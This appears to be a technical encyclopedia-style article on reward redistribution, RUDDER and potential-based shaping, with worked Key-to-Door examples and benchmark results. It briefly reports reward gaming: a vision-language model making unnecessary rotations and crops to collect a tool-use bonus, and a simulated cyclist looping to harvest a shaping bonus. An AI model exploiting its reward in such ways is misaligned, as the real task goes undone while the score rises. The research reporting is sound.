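# Reward redistribution and learned credit assignment as substitutes for reward shaping

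## Delayed rewards, hand-made bonuses and the credit assignment problem

Reward redistribution and learned credit assignment are techniques for handling delayed rewards in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves its behaviour by trial and error. A chess program gets its result only after the last move, and a language model that writes a long proof may get a single mark for the final answer. Only some of the earlier steps contributed to that result, and learning is faster if training strengthens only those steps. Designers have traditionally added extra rewards by hand for steps that look useful. These techniques replace the designer's guess with an estimate that a model learns from the agent's experience.

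The underlying difficulty is the credit assignment problem, which is working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later outcome. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collected half a dozen later wordings and found that researchers agree on the informal idea but have no settled mathematical definition of credit. Much of the difficulty comes from luck, because an action may be followed by a reward it did not cause.

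### The Key-to-Door task

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, built a task that isolates the credit assignment problem. The agent first spends five seconds in a small maze where it can pick up a key, which gives no reward. It then spends 30 seconds in a room of apples worth 5 points each. Finally, it reaches a door that opens only if it has the key, with a goal worth 10 points behind it. Under their settings, an agent that collects every apple earns about 180 points from apples on average, with a standard deviation of about 25, so chance variation in the apple reward is typically larger than the reward behind the door.

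*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler grid version of the task, with 15 steps to find the key, 60 steps among apples worth 1 each, and a door worth 5. *Look Back* (2026) tests its method on a linear variant with random distractor rewards.

A smaller version of the task is simple enough to work through by hand. The agent takes the key with probability 0.5. It then collects a random number of apples, with mean $m$, each worth a reward of 1. The number of apples does not depend on whether the agent took the key. Finally, the agent tries the door with probability 0.8, which earns a reward of 5 if it has the key and nothing if it does not.

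### States, actions and values

One run through the task is an *episode*. At each step the agent is in a *state* (here, how far it has got and whether it holds the key), chooses an *action*, and receives a *reward*, which may be zero. Its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$; the 0.5 and 0.8 above make up a policy. The *return* is the sum of all rewards in the episode. An agent that takes the key, collects three apples and opens the door gets a return of 8. The aim of learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

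Many algorithms also multiply each reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so the return becomes $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. Discounting makes learning more stable because distant rewards add less noise. It also limits how far ahead a reward can be and still affect training, to roughly a multiple of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which Hung and colleagues regard as the underlying cause of the difficulty with long tasks. The small example has no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

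Three more quantities describe how good a state or action is. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The *value* $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might pick, weighted by how likely it is to pick each one. The *advantage* $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. In the small example, these quantities are as follows.

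| State and action | Q-value | Value of the state | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, take the key | $4 + m$ | $2 + m$ | $+2$ |
| Start, leave the key | $m$ | $2 + m$ | $-2$ |
| At the door with the key, try it | 5 | 4 | $+1$ |
| At the door with the key, walk away | 0 | 4 | $-4$ |
| At the door without the key, either action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The key is worth 4 because the agent then tries the door only four times in five. A learning method has to discover the $+2$ advantage of taking the key even though the environment gives no reward at that moment.

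### Learning from a late reward

The most direct approach is Monte Carlo averaging. To estimate the Q-value of taking the key, the agent plays many episodes in which it takes the key and averages their returns. The average is right in the long run, but single episodes can mislead. Suppose the agent takes the key, finds three apples and opens the door, for a return of 8. In the next episode it leaves the key, finds nine apples and gets 9. Comparing only these two episodes would suggest that taking the key lowers the return.

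Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) give a starker case in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their high-variance version has ten apples, worth either 10 or 100 points in total depending on the episode, and a door that gives 1 point. An agent that always collects the apples and never takes the key learns to expect 55 points. If it then takes the key and opens the door, its estimated advantage is $+46$ when the apples are worth 100 and $-44$ when they are worth 10, although the true gain is 1 in both cases.

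Temporal-difference learning avoids waiting for the whole return. After every step the agent moves its value estimate for the state it has just left towards the reward it received plus its current estimate for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. The estimate $V(s_{t+1})$ already averages over past luck, so the noise is much lower, but learning is slower. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, all estimates start at zero, and the agent opens the door in three successive episodes, ignoring the apples. The first success raises the estimate for the state just before the door to 0.5. The second raises the estimate one state earlier to 0.05, and the third raises the estimate one state before that to 0.005. In Raposo and colleagues' grid, 60 apple steps separate the key from the door. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina,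 Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. Practical algorithms often blend the two approaches and carry information back several steps at a time, which reduces both weaknesses but removes neither. The standard agent that Raposo and colleagues trained on the grid learned to gather all the apples but never learned to fetch the key consistently.

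Both methods estimate values. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, and the simplest of them is REINFORCE. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and $G_t$ for the return from step $t$ on, the update after an episode is

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t .$$

Each gradient term gives the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and the return sets the size of the push. A good episode therefore makes every action the agent took in it more likely, useful or not. In the small example, let a single parameter be the log-odds of taking the key. At probability 0.5, its gradient term is $+0.5$ when the agent takes the key and $-0.5$ when it does not. The episode with a return of 8 pushes the parameter up by 4 and the one with a return of 9 pushes it down by 4.5, so the agent becomes slightly less likely to take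 the key. Averaged over many episodes, the push is $+1$ whatever the value of $m$, so the method is correct in expectation. Subtracting a baseline such as $V(s_t)$ from the return removes the effect of the average number of apples but leaves the variation due to luck in each episode.

Hung and colleagues worked out how badly that luck hurts. For the update to behaviour in the key phase, the ratio of signal to noise is approximately

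$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{\text{Var}[\text{apple reward}] \cdot C + \text{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no apples}]}$$

where $C$ does not depend on the rewards. Once the apple variance is large, doubling it halves the ratio, and the agent needs twice as many episodes to learn equally well. Their experiments agree. With no discounting, an agent with an ordinary recurrent network learned to fetch the key when the apple variance was small, and did progressively worse as they raised the variance from 25 to 361 with the average apple reward held fixed.

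The same problem arises in language models, where episodes are much longer. Each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action, and the reward is often a single score for the final answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets that same advantage. If two answers in a group of eight are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, each token in a correct answer gets about $+1.7$ and each token in a wrong one about $-0.6$. Within a correct answer, the step that solved the problem gets the same credit as a page-long detour that didn't help. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls this a crude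 approximation that works for shorter answers. DeepSeek-R1, by comparison, averages about 23,000 tokens per answer on one recent mathematics competition.

### Hand-made bonuses and how agents exploit them

Designers have good reason to add rewards when the signal is this weak, because outcome rewards alone often fail. In Key-to-Door, the obvious fix is to reward the agent for picking up the key, a technique called reward shaping. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains a model to judge long answers by searching for evidence, found that rewarding only the final judgement led to too little searching, while rewarding tool use regardless of the judgement led to too much. The final design therefore rewards tool use only when the judgement is correct.

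In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images, some of them rotated or flipped, by writing code that corrects the image first. Outcome rewards alone tended to produce brittle behaviour and abnormal rates of tool use, so they added a bonus for the first correct use of each tool the problem required. During training the model could learn to try a 90-degree rotation, then 180, then 270, to be sure of collecting the bonus, even when the first rotation had already fixed the image. It might also keep cropping an image for tiny gains in a crop-quality score long after it had the answer. Guo and colleagues responded with penalties, including one for taking more than one extra turn beyond the number of required tools. They observed this behaviour in training and didn't measure how often it occurred, but the mechanism is clear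 enough, since the bonus rewarded tool calls and so encouraged the model to make unnecessary ones. The penalties are hand-made terms too, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added shaping term gives the policy something else to exploit.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a simulated cyclist a bonus meant to guide it towards a goal, but the cyclist rode in a loop, collecting the bonus again and again.

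A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that rules out such loops. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds a bonus $F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. The terms cancel in pairs over an episode, so if the final state has potential zero, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This sum depends only on the starting state, so the optimal policies stay the same. Without discounting, the bonuses around a loop add up to zero. In the small Key-to-Door example, with a potential of 4 for holding the key and 0 otherwise, the agent receives a bonus of 4 when it picks up the key and loses it when the episode ends. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse result, that a bonus of any other form may make a suboptimal policy come out best unless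 the designer can assume more about the environment.

### Learned substitutes

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but someone still has to know which states are promising, and the bonus may not help much. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three earlier methods for keeping an exploration bonus from changing the optimal policy. In the exploration-heavy video game Montezuma's Revenge, none of them beat the unmodified bonus. Learned credit assignment methods try to learn which states are promising from the agent's own episodes, and they differ in what they alter.

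Some methods move the reward to earlier steps. In the small example, the agent would receive 4 when it takes the key, before the first apple, and later 1 more if it opens the door or $-4$ if it walks away. These rewards always add up to the original reward at the door, 5 or 0, so every policy keeps its expected return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call such schemes return-equivalent.

Hindsight methods instead leave the reward at the step when the door opens and reweight the policy update. If the door opened, the agent must have taken the key, so the probability of that action in hindsight is 1, while the policy had given it a probability of only 0.5. These methods turn the gap between the two probabilities into a weight on the key action. Picking up a particular apple is no more likely in episodes where the door opened than in the others, so it gets no credit for opening it.

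A learned bonus is the method most similar to a hand-made bonus. Raposo and colleagues train a network to estimate how much later reward a state predicts, and add that estimate to the agent's reward when it enters the state. Taking the key might then earn an extra 4, and the agent would still receive the full 5 at the door. The total no longer matches the reward the environment gave, so an error in the network can change which policy scores best, just as a designer's bad guess can.

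## The view that a reward can be moved in time without changing the goal

For an agent that maximises its total reward, the timing of each reward does not affect which policy is best. Arjona-Medina and colleagues based RUDDER on this observation. They proved that moving the reward does not change the optimal policies, identified the redistribution that makes learning easiest, and showed how simple learning then becomes. Their theorems describe an ideal redistribution, which RUDDER approximates with a recurrent neural network.

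### Return equivalence

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state and of the reward depend only on the current state and action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a wider class, the *sequence-Markov decision process* (SDP). An SDP still has Markov transitions and a policy that depends only on the current state, but its reward may depend on anything that has happened in the episode. Every MDP is therefore also an SDP. They need the wider class because the best redistributed reward usually depends on the previous step as well as the current one.

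An episode is a sequence $s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T, a_T$, and $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows action $a_t$. A tilde marks the original process, so $\tilde{G}_0$ is the original return and $\tilde{q}_t$ is the original Q-value of taking $a_t$ in $s_t$ under policy $\pi$.

Two SDPs are *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are *strictly* return-equivalent if the expected return also matches for every possible episode:

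$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{G}_0 \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T, a_T] = \mathbb{E}[G_0 \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T, a_T].$$

Strict return-equivalence implies return-equivalence, but not the other way around. Suppose the agent sees a coin toss and receives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A scheme that gives 0.5 for either result has the same expected return as the original under every policy, so it is return-equivalent. It is not strictly return-equivalent, because the return of each episode is off by 0.5, too high for tails and too low for heads.

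The strict definition uses an expectation because a reward can be random even when the whole sequence of states and actions is known. If the prize behind the door were worth 10 or 0 with equal odds, a scheme that always gave 5 for opening it would be strictly return-equivalent, although it would never match the actual reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues allow a redistribution to spread either the return actually received or its expectation. Only the first kind is a conserving redistribution, meaning that its rewards add up to the actual return in every episode.

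Theorem 1 is that a redistribution leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof takes a few lines. The probability $p_\pi(\tau)$ of an episode $\tau$ depends on the policy and on the transitions, and a redistribution alters neither. Therefore

$$v_0^\pi = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\, \mathbb{E}[G_0 \mid \tau] = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\, \mathbb{E}[\tilde{G}_0 \mid \tau] = \tilde{v}_0^\pi .$$

Every policy keeps the same expected return $v_0^\pi$, so the best policy is still best, and the ranking of the other policies and the gaps between their returns also stay the same.

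Another weakness of Theorem 1 is that it covers useless redistributions as well as useful ones. A scheme that gave 1,000 points for bumping into a wall and subtracted them at the end of the episode would satisfy it, and so would leaving the reward where it was. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any particular algorithm will find the best policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to prove, because learning can settle at a stable point that isn't optimal.

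### Removing the delay

To tell good redistributions from bad ones, Arjona-Medina and colleagues measure how much reward is still to come after each action. They define

$$\kappa(m, t-1) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{m} R_{t+1+\tau} \,\middle|\, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}\right],$$

which is the expected sum of the next $m+1$ rewards after the immediate one for action $a_{t-1}$. The important case runs to the end of the episode. Let $\kappa_t$ stand for the expected sum of every reward after the immediate one for $a_t$. If $q_t$ is the Q-value of that action and $\bar{r}_t$ its expected immediate reward, then

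$$q_t = \bar{r}_t + \kappa_t .$$

In the original key task without apples, taking the key has an immediate reward of 0 and a $\kappa$ of 4, so all of its value comes from later rewards. A redistribution is *optimal* if $\kappa_t = 0$ at every step before the last. "Optimal" here describes how easy the rewards are to learn from under one policy, which may itself be poor.

*RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards* uses the example of a watch repairer to show why it helps to make expected future rewards zero. The repairer has to decide whether a certain brand is worth repairing, and knows the sale price but not the cost of the repair or of the later delivery. If the repairer can work out the brand's average delivery cost and book it at the time of the repair, no further costs are expected, and the repairer can decide by averaging the repair bills.

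Moving a reward earlier helps both standard methods of estimating values. It spares temporal-difference learning from passing a distant reward back one step at a time, and Monte Carlo averaging from including noisy later rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that a random late reward disturbs the estimates of many earlier states. The number of disturbed states grows exponentially with the delay at first, then roughly linearly once most earlier states are affected.

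Theorem 2 identifies the rewards that achieve this. It starts from an MDP that pays everything at the end of the episode, and considers redistributions in which each reward depends only on the current state and action and the ones just before. Such a redistribution is optimal for a policy $\pi$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid \text{steps } t-1 \text{ and } t] = \tilde{q}_t - \tilde{q}_{t-1} .$$

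Each action earns the change it makes to the expected final reward. The first action has no predecessor, so it earns $\tilde{q}_0$ in full.

The redistributed rewards after step $t$ have an expected sum of zero. When they are added up, the Q-values in between cancel, leaving $\tilde{q}_T - \tilde{q}_t$. The original process gives reward only at the end, so $\tilde{q}_t$ is the average of $\tilde{q}_T$ over all the ways the episode might continue, and the difference averages to zero. Each later reward also averages to zero on its own.

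For the converse, if the expected future reward is zero after every action $a_t$, the expected return of the whole episode equals the sum of the rewards so far. Because the two processes are strictly return-equivalent, this expected return also equals the Q-value $\tilde{q}_t$. The sum of rewards therefore matches the Q-value at every step, so each new reward must equal the change in the Q-value since the previous step.

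If the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Q-value is the probability of success, and the formula gives each step a reward equal to the change in that probability. A step that raises the chance of finishing a proof from 30% to 50% receives 0.2, and a mistake that lowers it back to 30% receives −0.2.

### The key and the door, step by step

In the small Key-to-Door example without the apples, taking the key has a Q-value of 4 and comes first, so it earns the full $+4$. Opening the door then earns $5 - 4 = +1$, and walking away instead earns $0 - 4 = -4$. Without the key, every Q-value and every reward is 0.

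| What the agent does | Probability | Reward at the key | Reward at the door | Total | Original return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, opens the door | 0.4 | $+4$ | $+1$ | 5 | 5 |
| Takes the key, walks away | 0.1 | $+4$ | $-4$ | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the key | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals match on every path. An agent that has just taken the key expects $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-4) = 0$ from the door, so $\kappa$ is zero as required. If there were 60 uneventful steps between the key and the door, the Q-value would stay at 4 and each of those steps would earn no reward. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same research group, describes the method as using steps in the Q-function, which are jumps that occur when the agent completes a sub-task.

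These rewards suit an agent that tries the door four times in five. Suppose the agent improves and always tries the door. The path totals have not changed, so the scheme is still return-equivalent, and taking the key now correctly leads to $4 + 1 = 5$ points. But $\kappa$ after taking the key has risen from 0 to 1, so an agent that looked only at the immediate reward of 4 would undervalue the key.

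Arjona-Medina and colleagues deal with this by changing the redistribution gradually as the agent learns. They also propose a direct correction, which estimates $\kappa$ by temporal-difference learning and adds the step-to-step change in $\kappa$ to each reward. In the example, the correction adds 1 at the key and subtracts 1 at the door. Taking the key then earns 5 and opening the door earns 0, so the total is still 5.

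### Learning by averaging

Theorem 3 describes what an agent can do with an optimal redistribution. The new Q-values satisfy

$$q_t = \bar{r}_t = \tilde{q}_t - \psi^\pi(s_t),$$

where $\psi^\pi(s_t)$ is the average original Q-value of the step that led to $s_t$. This offset depends on the state but not on the action. The policy chooses $a_t$ by looking only at $s_t$, so the choice carries no extra information about how the agent got there. Since every action in a state has the same offset, it does not affect which action is best, and it cancels out of the advantage.

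The example confirms this. At the door with the key, the offset is 4 and the expected immediate rewards are $+1$ and $-4$, the same as the original advantages. At the start there is no earlier step, so the offset is 0 and the rewards are 4 and 0. Subtracting their average under the policy, which is 2, gives the original advantages of $+2$ and $-2$.

To estimate Q-values, the agent only has to average the redistributed reward it receives each time it takes a given action in a given state. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that this turns the task into a contextual bandit, a much simpler problem in which the value of each choice is revealed immediately. Data gathered by a different policy also works, because changing the policy changes only the offset.

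The gain is larger when the apples are put back. Theorem 2 assumes a single reward at the end, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that a task with rewards along the way can be put in this form without changing its optimal policies. The state keeps a running total of the rewards, and the environment gives that total when the episode ends. Under an optimal redistribution, taking the key then earns $4 + m$ immediately and leaving it earns $m$, however many apples the agent later finds. Luck with the apples shows up as rewards in the apple room, where it averages to zero. With ordinary returns, taking the key looked like a mistake when an episode with it returned 8 and one without it returned 9. With the redistributed rewards, one episode of each kind would be enough to show that taking the key is worth 4 more.

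### Why the new reward needs a memory

In the key example, the reward could have been Markov. The previous Q-value is always 4 when the agent stands at the door with the key, so the current state and action determine the reward. Usually, though, an agent can reach the same state by several routes with different previous Q-values, so the current state and action are not enough.

Suppose the agent first picks one of two boxes, then always tries the door. The left box contains the key in nine episodes out of ten, and the right box in three out of ten. Picking the left box is then worth 4.5 and picking the right one 1.5. Opening the door is worth 5 after either box, so by Theorem 2 it should earn 0.5 after the left box and 3.5 after the right. Arriving without a key should earn −4.5 after the left box and −1.5 after the right. The reward for the same action in the same state therefore has to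 depend on which box the agent picked.

A Markov reward would have to pay one fixed amount $x$ for trying the door with the key and another fixed amount $y$ for trying it without. For the expected future reward to be zero after either box, these amounts must satisfy

$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3x + 0.7y = 0,$$

and the only solution is $x = y = 0$. All the reward would then have to come when the agent picks a box. RUDDER's reward for an action depends on the history up to that action and not on the state that follows, so it could not take account of what was in the box. An episode with an empty box would pay as much as one with a key, which breaks the rule that every episode keeps its total.

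The general proof by Arjona-Medina and colleagues uses the same idea with a matrix of transition probabilities. If the matrix has full rank and at least as many rows as columns, only rewards of zero average to zero from every starting point. An optimal redistribution is therefore impossible in general with a Markov reward. The Bellman equation, the recursive formula for Q-values behind temporal-difference learning, also no longer holds for the new process. This is why they need SDPs, although the reward only has to take account of one earlier step.

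### What the theory assumes

The theorems apply to tasks with finitely many states and actions. Episodes must either have a fixed maximum length or end in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which gives no further reward. The discount factor must be 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward moved 60 steps earlier would count for about 1.8 times as much, so equal total rewards would no longer guarantee equal returns.

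Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose the undiscounted setting because discounting hides much of the difficulty they want to solve. They argue that most practical tasks, such as driving to an address or cooking a meal, have a natural end at which someone can judge whether the agent succeeded. They expect the general approach to extend to endless tasks with discounting, but in those tasks one can no longer collect all the rewards into a single final reward, as in the apple example.

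### Comparison with potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping also adds rewards that cancel over an episode, except for a remainder that *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives as $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ after $T$ steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that single moves around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, although the cancellation prevents the full loop from increasing total return. Redistributed rewards can likewise be large at one step as long as lower rewards at later steps offset the excess.

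Arjona-Medina and colleagues remove this remainder by giving the first and last states a potential of zero, adding an artificial state at each end if necessary. The bonuses then sum to zero, so shaping becomes a special case of a strictly return-equivalent redistribution. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which divides a team's reward among time steps and team members, uses the connection in the other direction, justifying its guarantee by showing that its new reward fits the potential-based form.

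Redistribution allows more freedom than shaping because its rewards can depend on actions and on the past. Some extensions of shaping also use actions, but a potential that depends on the action shifts the Q-values of different actions by different amounts. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must then add the potential back when it chooses an action, or it may choose the wrong one. RUDDER's optimal rewards don't require this correction because they shift the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

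One of these extensions, look-back advice, is very similar to RUDDER. Its bonus is $\Phi(s_t, a_t) - \gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. With no discounting and the original Q-values as the potential, this is the formula in Theorem 2. According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, the decisive difference is that shaping methods keep the original reward and add their bonus to it. The agent would still receive the reward of 5 for the door at the end, and temporal-difference learning would still have to propagate that reward back to the key, which can take exponentially many updates. Eligibility traces, a standard technique that spreads each update over many earlier steps, do not solve the problem. With a typical trace setting of 0.9 and no discounting, less than 0.2% of an update reaches a step 60 places back. RUDDER replaces the original reward, so an optimal redistribution leaves no delayed reward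 to propagate.

This argument is right about poorly chosen potentials but doesn't hold for shaping in general. The earlier potential of 4 for holding the key gives the agent $+4$ when it picks up the key. Opening the door then gives the original 5 minus the lost potential of 4, for a net reward of $+1$, and walking away gives $-4$. These are exactly RUDDER's rewards. The original reward is still there, but the lost potential cancels the part of it that the agent already expected. More generally, a potential equal to the policy's exact value function makes the expected future reward zero after every action, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues mention in their appendix. The more inaccurate the potential is, the more the agent must still learn from the delayed reward, which keeps shaping slow. In their experiments, shaping was far slower than RUDDER, even with potentials derived from RUDDER's own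 network.

The ideal version of either method also depends on knowing the values in advance. Theorem 2 defines the best rewards in terms of the original Q-values, and an agent that had those would not need redistribution. Arjona-Medina and colleagues answer that a rough estimate is still useful. Predicting the return of a finished episode is an ordinary supervised learning problem, and a model that finds the largest jumps in the Q-value removes most of the delay. An extra reward at the end of each episode makes up the difference between the predicted and actual returns, so the totals still match when the model is wrong.

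## The view that a sequence model can find the steps that earned the return

To approximate the ideal redistribution, Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a network to predict the return from the record of a finished episode, then use its predictions to decide which steps should get the reward. They call this *return decomposition*. They reason that a network can predict returns well only if it has learned to recognize the events that determine them, so the steps where its prediction jumps deserve the credit.

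### From predictions to rewards

RUDDER's predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps information in memory cells. After every step $t$ it outputs a prediction $g_t$ of the return of the whole episode. Training penalizes the difference between the last prediction and the actual return and, with less weight, the same difference for every earlier prediction. The penalties on earlier predictions encourage the network to change its prediction as soon as something that affects the return happens.

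Each step earns the change in the prediction, and one extra reward after the last step makes up whatever is missing:

$$R_{t+1} = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad R_{T+2} = \tilde{G}_0 - g_T,$$

where $g_{-1} = 0$ and $\tilde{G}_0$ is the return the environment paid. In the small Key-to-Door example without apples, a perfect network would predict 4 once the agent has the key and 5 once it opens the door. A half-trained network might predict 3.5 and 4.6. The key then earns 3.5, the door earns 1.1, and the final correction adds 0.4, for a total of 5.

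The correction ensures that the redistributed rewards add up to the original return, but a bad network still doesn't speed up learning. If the network always predicted 0, the correction would be the full 5, and the reward would still arrive at the end. Even a perfect network needs the correction when the reward is partly random, because it can only predict the average reward.

The predictions resemble a value function, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tried using an LSTM as one. This failed because the return still depends heavily on chance early in an episode, so the predictions are poor. Differences between predictions are less affected by these errors, since two consecutive predictions share most of their error and subtraction removes the shared part. The network also learns from the end of the episode backwards. Late predictions are easier, and their errors train the network to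 store the earlier events that matter. In one task, RUDDER found the solution while the LSTM's predictions were still too inaccurate to use as values.

### Three ways to divide up a prediction

Contribution analysis measures how much each input contributed to a network's output. Arjona-Medina and colleagues contrast it with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. The output can have almost no sensitivity to a decisive action, because a slightly different version of that action would have led to the same prediction.

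They consider three methods of contribution analysis. The first is the difference between consecutive predictions, as above. The second, integrated gradients, compares the real input with a neutral baseline and adds up the network's gradients along the path between them. The third, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the final prediction back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it.

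Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer prediction differences because they use only what has happened so far. The other two methods look at the whole sequence, so the reward for picking up the key could depend on what the agent did 50 steps later, which makes the reward noisier. Prediction differences also let RUDDER compute rewards while a game is still running. The other methods do work in simple cases, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues used one of them, relevance propagation, in a small task where the agent alternates between charging and discharging.

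### Explaining away

A network can predict the return perfectly and still assign credit to the wrong step. At the door, the state records whether the agent has the key, so a network that reads this state can predict the reward from the last step alone, without remembering when the agent picked up the key. Its prediction may then change only at the door, so redistribution leaves the reward there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*, because the later state accounts for the return and the action that caused it receives no credit.

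The remedy is to feed the network the changes between consecutive steps instead of the states. The entry that records whether the agent has the key is then zero except at the step where the agent picks it up, so the network has to store that event to predict the return. The argument depends on the assumption that the changes are statistically independent, so that no later change reveals an earlier one. Real tasks can violate this assumption. For example, if the agent walks to the door only when it has the key, the walk reveals that it picked up the key earlier.

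The choice of an LSTM also matters, because a feedforward network has no memory and makes a fresh prediction from every state and action. Suppose the correct prediction stays at 4 while the agent walks through the apple room, but the network outputs 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 on successive steps. The agent then receives $-0.3$ and $+0.2$ for steps that made no difference. An LSTM reuses what it has stored, so its prediction tends to stay the same until it stores something new, and its errors on neighbouring steps are similar enough to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. For their artificial tasks, Arjona-Medina and colleagues removed the LSTM's output gate and its forget gate, which erases memory.

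### RUDDER's artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three tasks, each to expose a weakness in an established method, and ran 100 trials at each setting. In the first, an agent on a grid can either defuse a bomb, which half the time earns it a reward of 1,000 at the end, or collect small immediate rewards for running away. This is hard for temporal-difference learning, which has to propagate the late reward back past the immediate ones. The second task is a tree in which only the first choice between two branches matters and everything afterwards is random, which makes Monte Carlo averages very noisy. RUDDER was significantly faster than all the competing methods on both of these tasks, and its advantage grew with the delay.

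The third task, Trace-Back, tests potential-based shaping. Only the first two moves affect the reward. The right pair of moves gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. With a delay of 6 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,000 episodes, the best shaping method about 4,000, and Q-learning with eligibility traces about 14,700. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER still needed only about 1,050, while the best shaping method needed 35,900 and Q-learning 187,000.

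Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe RUDDER as exponentially faster here, but their figures for Q-learning grow roughly with the square of the delay. That is slower than exponential growth, though the gap is still enormous. They left Monte Carlo learning out of this comparison and acknowledge that it would solve the task very quickly, because the task lacks the noise that hinders it. Each task therefore shows that RUDDER avoids one weakness, and a method that fails on one task may do well on another.

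Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, independently implemented RUDDER on a watch-repair task in which a single decision at the start determines the return 50 steps later. Over 20 random seeds, RUDDER took an average of 3,327 episodes to converge, compared with 1,532 for Selvakumar's own method. That method uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state the agent's actions control, and gives credit only to the decisions that change them. The task suits such a test because the agent can see the whole state, which has only a few components, but the result suggests that when the causal structure is simple enough to test for directly, training a network to predict returns is a slow way to find it.

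### Atari

For a harder test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three random seeds per game. The LSTM read chunks of about 500 steps rather than whole games.

The Atari version computes one advantage from the original rewards and another from the redistributed rewards, then mixes them according to how well the LSTM predicted the return. If the prediction error exceeds a fifth of the maximum, the agent uses only the original rewards. This protects the agent from a bad network, but it also means the results don't test redistribution alone.

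RUDDER ended with higher scores on 29 games and the baseline on 21, and they tied on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Even if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23, which counts the ties for the baseline, about half the time. The stronger evidence comes from four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose because high scores in them depend on learning from delayed rewards.

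| Game | PPO, final score | RUDDER, final score | PPO, average during training | RUDDER, average during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 | 61.5 | 179 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 | 1,393 | 1,918 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | 738 | 885 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | 1,105 | 2,462 |

The gains in Bowling and Seaquest are large on both measures. In Solaris, much of the final gap comes from the baseline getting worse late in training. The redistributed rewards also make sense to a human viewer. In Bowling they go to the actions that steer the ball towards the pins, and in Seaquest they go to surfacing for oxygen.

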